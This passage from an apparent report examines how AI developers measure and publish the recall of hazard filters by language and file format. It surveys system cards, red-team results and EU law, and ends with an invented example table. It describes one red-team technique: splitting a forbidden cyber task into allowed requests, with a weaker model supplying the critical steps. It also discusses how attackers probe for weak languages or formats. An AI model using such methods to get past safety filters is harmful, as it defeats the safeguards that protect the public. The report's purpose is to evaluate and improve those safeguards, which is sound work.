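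Applying a correction calculated in Hindi to Marathi and Nepali would bias the results if the errors differed even slightly between the languages. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) makes this argument about comparisons of chatbots' answers about an election, but it applies to languages too. The paper's method instead uses the other tasks to learn how automated scores relate to human judgements, adjusts the scores accordingly, and then corrects them with labels from the task in question. The paper proves that merely rescaling or shifting the scores in the adjustment step brings no lasting gain over the single-task method, so the extra work helps only if the relationship is curved. For the translated proxies, the automated result is only a yes or no, which leaves no curve to learn. To benefit,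 the team would need to use the classifier's scores, and it would still need some human translations in every language.

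## Reporting coverage, and what developers publish today

After testing, a team has counts for some cells, predictions for others and nothing for the rest, and must decide how much of this to publish. Developers' current documents are only partly useful as examples. Most of their figures describe how an AI model responds to requests, and none of the tests described below measures a filter on retrieved documents separately by language or file format. To compare these figures, a reader needs to know each figure's date and metric, whether the developer tested the model or the filter, and whether the result is split by language, format or modality.

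### Tests of the model and tests of the filter

Developers usually publish a system card, which describes a model's capabilities and safety tests, when they release a major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) covers both the model and the filters around it. Its image tests measured how often the model responded safely to disallowed requests that combined text and pictures, so a high score doesn't show that any filter recognised the pictures. OpenAI states that the biology refusal scores, 0.998 on severe prompts and 0.970 on dual-use ones, also cover only the model's responses.

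The card reports separately on the misuse monitor, which has the same two-stage design as the one in ChatGPT agent. This time OpenAI reports the combined performance of both stages, so readers don't have to estimate how much their misses overlap. The test examples, which subject experts checked, were borderline cases from real traffic, conversations found by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour not seen in real use. The set is meant to be difficult, so the results don't measure recall on ordinary hazardous traffic. The description doesn't mention languages or file types. It says the system scans messages in the conversation, but doesn't specify whether a page fetched by a tool counts as a message.

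Astra also has classifiers that read the model's internal activations as it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the answer for a second check, which can block it. These classifiers act after the model has read a document, so they don't replace a hazard filter. Because OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model, their recall has to be measured again after every model change.

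Some published figures measure the model and the filter together. SecureBio ran the BioTIER benchmark on a safeguarded version of Astra, which refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of benign requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. The benchmark doesn't distinguish a block by the system from an evasive answer by the model, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

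Rerouting makes outside tests even harder. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. A tester who sees an answer therefore can't tell whether the filter missed the request without a record of the filter's decision.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, defines overall recall as the share of harmful cybersecurity examples that the classifiers flag across all categories. It says that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate this evaluation". A reader needs the number of examples to interpret a perfect score. By the rule of three, no misses in 50 examples would allow a miss rate of up to 6%, and no misses in 1,000 a rate of up to 0.3%. A saturated test also can't show whether the next version of the filter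 is better.

In the same card, Anthropic reports block rates for one test separately for source code and compiled programs. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities only in source code, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack it. Anthropic also notes that the filter on another model, Claude Sonnet 5, fails to catch all of the forbidden requests about compiled programs. Because the split follows a difference in policy, it doesn't show whether the filter treats the same content equally in two formats. Anthropic drew the examples from traffic its monitoring probes had flagged, and a language model labelled them. The test therefore excludes requests the probes missed, which is the same bias that affects a sample of documents a filter has already blocked.

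The card reports tests of harmful requests across 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic ran the model without its production safeguards and pooled the results across languages. The share of harmless responses was 94.67% through the API and 99.53% in the consumer app, where Anthropic adds its own instructions to the model. A lower rate in one language might not be visible in the pooled figures.

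Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model's cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Claude Opus 5 and are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1. Anthropic has also temporarily widened the safety margin on these safeguards. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5*, such a margin means setting the classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign. For a document filter, widening the margin would be like lowering the threshold, which doesn't help with scans that the extractor can't read.

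### Results from attacks

Other figures measure how hard it is to defeat a filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic filter that screens conversations for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper's main measure is the number of serious vulnerabilities that red teamers find per thousand attempts. A vulnerability is serious if a single method of attack gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

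Red teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, the lowest rate of the four systems tested. The previous version had five in 569,000. If the final system were no better than that version, red teamers would still have found one or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, 13 in 695,000, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The rate also depends on who is attacking, since red teamers who never try Hindi won't find weaknesses in how the system handles it.

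Cunningham and colleagues also ran the final system on a month of real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. False alarms therefore made up at most 0.05% of queries. This helps estimate how often the filter would disrupt ordinary users, but not how many hazards it missed.

Attack tests can find problems that measuring recall would miss. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had divided a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic allows. Four of those ten led to a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. A filter that flags every harmful example in a test set can still miss this kind of attack, because each request on its own is correctly labelled harmless.

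### Scores in 14 languages that don't measure classification

The most detailed language table in these documents is in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, published on 29 October 2025. The report covers two open-weight models that label text according to a policy the user provides. On a general-knowledge exam that professionals translated into 14 languages, the larger model, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 85.3% in Spanish, 81.6% in Hindi, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI warns that the exam doesn't directly assess how well the models classify content.

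A 25-point gap between Spanish and Yoruba suggests where classification may be weaker, but it can't be converted into a difference in recall. Recognising that a page is about viruses may take much less understanding of Yoruba than answering an exam question, while recognising the one dangerous detail in a protocol may take more.

The report does not break down its classification scores by language. The larger model had an F1 score of 82.9% on an older OpenAI moderation set and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of users' messages to a chatbot. On an internal test with several policies at once, it got 46.3% of the texts right, but an answer counted as correct only if it matched the labels for every policy. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right for only 47% of texts. Both models read only text, so any result for scans or recordings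 would also depend on the tool that extracts the text.

| Document and test | Date | What was tested | Metric | Languages or formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Astra image tests | September 2026 | Model's responses | Share of safe responses | Requests combining text and images |
| OpenAI, Astra misuse monitor | September 2026 | Filter on conversations, both stages | End-to-end performance | None named in the description |
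| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 cyber classifiers | September 2026 | Filter in use | Recall across all categories | None named in the description |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 vulnerability finding | September 2026 | Filter in use | Block rate | Source code and compiled programs, separately |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 harmful requests | September 2026 | Model without production safeguards | Share of harmless responses | Seven languages, pooled |
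| Cunningham and colleagues | January 2026 | Filter on conversations | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts; flag rate | No split in the main comparison |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard classification | October 2025 | Text classifier | Accuracy and F1 | No split |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard exam | October 2025 | The same model answering questions | Accuracy | 14 languages, separately |

System cards can also change after publication. OpenAI updated Astra's card on three dates in September, and one change corrected health scores affected by a misconfigured test. Anyone quoting a figure should record the card's version as well as the model.

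### Supported languages and file types

Companies that sell moderation services tend to publish lists of what their products accept. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Content Safety listed eight languages on which the company had trained and tested its main models. Microsoft said the service could work in many others, with varying quality, and advised customers to do their own testing. Amazon offered one tier of Bedrock Guardrails for English, French and Spanish and another for more than 60 languages. Google's documentation for Model Armor listed the file types it could screen, including PDF, Word, PowerPoint and Excel.

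Such a list is a starting point for choosing cells, but it doesn't show what share of harmful documents the service catches in any of them. For example, "PDF" might mean only PDFs with a text layer, which a customer can check by submitting a scanned marker file. A language might be on the list because the underlying model was trained on it, even if nobody measured the filter's recall in that language.

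OpenAI came closer to publishing a measurement in September 2024, when it announced its omni-moderation model. It reported a 42% improvement over the previous model on an internal test in 40 languages, with better results in 98% of them. But a relative improvement can start from a very low base. If the metric were recall, a rise from 0.30 to 0.43 would be an improvement of about 42%, and the filter would still miss most of the harmful text.

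### What European law asks of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires accuracy reporting by language for a different kind of filter, automated content moderation. Under Article 15, online services that moderate content must publish reports on their use of automation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Under Article 42, very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report at least every six months and break these indicators down by each official language of the member states. The EU has 24 official languages.

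The Act doesn't define accuracy. If it means the share of correct decisions, the filter in the first invented example scores 98.8% despite missing a fifth of the hazards, and a filter that never flagged anything would score 99%. The 2023 paper on operationalising the Act's accuracy requirement, discussed earlier, argues for reading the term as precision and recall, partly because the share of correct decisions is uninformative when violations are rare.

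A platform could also calculate its error rate from automated removals reversed on appeal. That rate would give some indication of precision but almost none of recall, because users rarely appeal when the filter misses their own posts. Few reversals in a language could mean that the filter is excellent or that it hardly ever removes anything.

The duty covers content that users provide to a platform, so it probably doesn't extend to pages that an AI system retrieves, and it doesn't require a breakdown by file format. It does show that lawmakers consider performance by language reasonable to publish. The precedent is weaker for weapons information, because a poor spam filter in Estonian does far less damage than a gap that helps someone obtain a dangerous protocol.

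### Should developers publish their gaps?

Outsiders can't judge a developer's safety claims from an overall figure. A customer who plans to use an AI system on Hindi scans needs to know the filter's recall on Hindi scans, and a regulator needs to know whether "our filter catches 95%" applies beyond English web pages. Publishing recall for each combination of language and format also gives developers a reason to fix the combinations where recall is low, and would help other companies that use the same extractor discover that they share a problem.

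The objection to publishing a table of weak cells is that attackers can use it to find gaps in the filter. Anthropic's framework rates the severity of a jailbreak by how much the attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone can find it. A blind spot for one language rates as severe on breadth and effort, since it would work for every subject and take little skill to exploit. Publishing the table also makes the blind spot easier to find.

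How much worse depends on what an attacker could discover without the table. Trying a few languages and formats takes little effort, and attackers would soon find out if a filter ignored all recordings. But they have to observe the filter's decisions, which may mean sending documents that resemble hazards, and those attempts can attract attention. OpenAI says that accounts that reach certain risk thresholds in its monitoring may face closer review, restrictions or a ban. Keeping the table secret therefore probably offers little protection for large, obvious gaps and somewhat more for gaps that would take hundreds of attempts to detect.

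Developers already publish some weaknesses. OpenAI states that its monitor for misaligned behaviour, which watches for an agent acting outside its user's instructions, doesn't cover Astra in one of its programming interfaces. This is a gap in coverage by route, though it helps an attacker less than a gap in a misuse filter would. The card also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, withstood only 5.8% of a set of high-risk biology attacks (95% interval 3.6% to 8.1%), while Astra withstood 97.3%. OpenAI notes that attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

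The safeguards section of the card summarizes an internal report that OpenAI's leadership used in deciding to release the model. The full report contains details OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication, including information that could help attackers.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends common disclosure rules under which developers publish their methods and aggregate results but keep sensitive test items private. Besides breakdowns by language and category of harm, it recommends reporting results by attack method and by disagreement between raters. Developers can easily follow both recommendations when only the test questions are sensitive, but doing so is harder when a result is itself sensitive, such as a recall of 0.40 on Hindi scans.

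### Publishing part of the results

A developer could publish a band for each cell, such as "above 0.85", "0.60 to 0.85" or "below 0.60", based on the lower end of the cell's interval. This gives customers enough information to choose a product, and it doesn't reward a developer for testing a cell with only a few documents, because a small sample pushes the lower end down. Bands still help an attacker, who mainly wants to know which cell is weakest and can find candidates in the lowest band. The developer can avoid this by publishing only the number of cells in each band, such as 31 of 160 in the lowest, but then a customer can't tell whether Hindi scans are among them.

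The full table could go to a regulator or an AI safety institute, which could check the public summary against it. Developers already share some sensitive material in this way. OpenAI gave selected outside parties the threat scenarios it uses to test its biological safeguards, and let testing companies see which stage of the safeguards had blocked their requests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers another channel, since companies that sign it send a safety report on their most capable models to the European Commission's AI Office. Confidential reporting works only if the recipient has the staff to check the figures and can act on them. Otherwise, it mostly helps the developer claim to have been open.

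A developer can also publish with redactions, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which has a section on the scope of its redactions. In a recall table, the developer could remove the names of the weakest cells but leave their sample sizes and intervals visible, so readers would know how many cells were weak and how weak they were.

The last option is to publish after repair. People who find software flaws commonly tell the supplier first and wait, often 90 days, before publishing. OpenAI, for example, is privately telling the software's maintainers about two previously unknown vulnerabilities that Astra found and used during a test. A developer could likewise fix a weak cell first, then publish the old and new recall together. Some repairs take much longer than 90 days, particularly if the classifier needs new training data in a language with little digital text. During the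 repair, the developer can reduce the risk by blocking files in that cell, though this also blocks harmless ones.

The best approach seems to be for the developer to publish exact figures for repaired or strong cells, and for gaps that anyone could find in a few attempts. The developer would give the remaining figures to the regulator or institute, with a deadline after which they become public even if the repair isn't finished. Without a deadline, the developer could keep an embarrassing figure private indefinitely by calling it dangerous.

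### A report by cell

The report can also use the three coverage tiers that the Frontier Model Forum recommends for choosing languages. A cell in the full tier has enough proxies for a margin of about 0.03 to 0.05 and, where possible, a sealed set. A cell in the basic tier has about 100 proxies. A cell in the minimum tier has only marker files and a measurement of text extraction, from which the team predicts recall. Languages and formats outside all three tiers should appear in the table as untested, so that readers don't mistake an omission for a good result.

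The Forum suggests a datasheet for each evaluation that covers the threat model, the baseline, language-specific context, cultural assumptions and limits on handling the material. A filter report should also give the version of every stage, the threshold, the labelling policy, how documents reached the filter and the rule for unreadable files.

In this invented example, the proxies are documents that the filter should block under its policy. The team tested the whole chain on retrieved documents, with the same threshold in every cell. Each tested cell also had 1,000 harmless documents.

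| Cell | Tier | Proxies flagged | Recall on proxies (95% interval) | Harmless documents flagged | Sealed hazards flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | Full | 357 of 384 | 0.93 (0.90–0.95) | 1.2% | 38 of 40 |
| Hindi web pages, Devanagari | Full | 269 of 384 | 0.70 (0.65–0.74) | 0.9% | 28 of 40 |
| Hindi web pages, Latin letters | Basic | 52 of 100 | 0.52 (0.42–0.62) | 0.7% | Not tested |
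| English scans | Basic | 80 of 100 | 0.80 (0.71–0.87) | 1.1% | Not tested |
| Hindi scans | Basic | 40 of 100 | 0.40 (0.31–0.50) | 0.6% | Not tested |
| Thai scans | Basic | 95 of 100 | 0.95 (0.89–0.98) | 61% | Not tested |
| Russian scans | Minimum | Not tested | Predicted 0.61 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Arabic recordings | Minimum | 0 of 5 marker files | Close to 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
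| Swahili scans | None | Not tested | Unknown | Not tested | Not tested |

The filter flagged 893 of the 1,168 proxies in the six measured cells, or 76%. Reporting only this overall rate would leave out the range across cells, from 40% to 95%.

The Thai result, which looks like the best in the table, is misleading because the filter also blocks 61% of the harmless Thai documents. This is probably because the extractor often returns nothing for Thai scans and the system blocks files with no text. In Hindi, the extractor may instead return garbled text, which the classifier passes. The reviewer should ask how the system handles unreadable files and what share of the flagged documents the classifier itself flagged.

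The reviewer needs to know who wrote the documents. If the Hindi pages are translations, the filter might score lower than 0.70 on pages originally written in Hindi. The reviewer would then also need to know which system translated them, whether someone checked every translation before the filter ran, and whether the filter uses the same translation system. For scans, the reviewer needs to know whether the team photographed clean printouts or collected old documents like those the AI system retrieves.

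The sealed hazards in the table cover only two cells, and the results there are close to the proxy results. This is some evidence that the proxies are useful for web pages in these two languages, but the reviewer should ask who found the hazardous documents and whether they used the filter to find them. The reviewer could also ask how many versions of the filter the developer ran on the sealed set before choosing this one.

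For Russian scans, the reviewer should ask how the team made the prediction and how well the same method predicted the cells the team did measure. A method that predicted 0.41 for Hindi scans and 0.79 for English ones deserves some trust. If it predicted 0.69 for Hindi scans, the predicted 0.61 for Russian scans isn't usable.

The marker files show that speech in Arabic recordings doesn't reach the filter. This is dangerous if the model can repeat the spoken marker words, because the model is then receiving content that the filter doesn't check. The developer should fix that before measuring anything else in the cell.

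The reviewer should ask whether the team chose its cells and sample sizes before seeing any results, and what has changed since the test. A new extractor could change the reported figures for every scan even if the classifier stayed the same. The reviewer should also ask what the system does with files from untested cells. If it lets Swahili scans through whenever the classifier gives them a low score, the developer has no basis for claiming any recall there, and a safety argument that covers all languages and formats should count that cell as unprotected.
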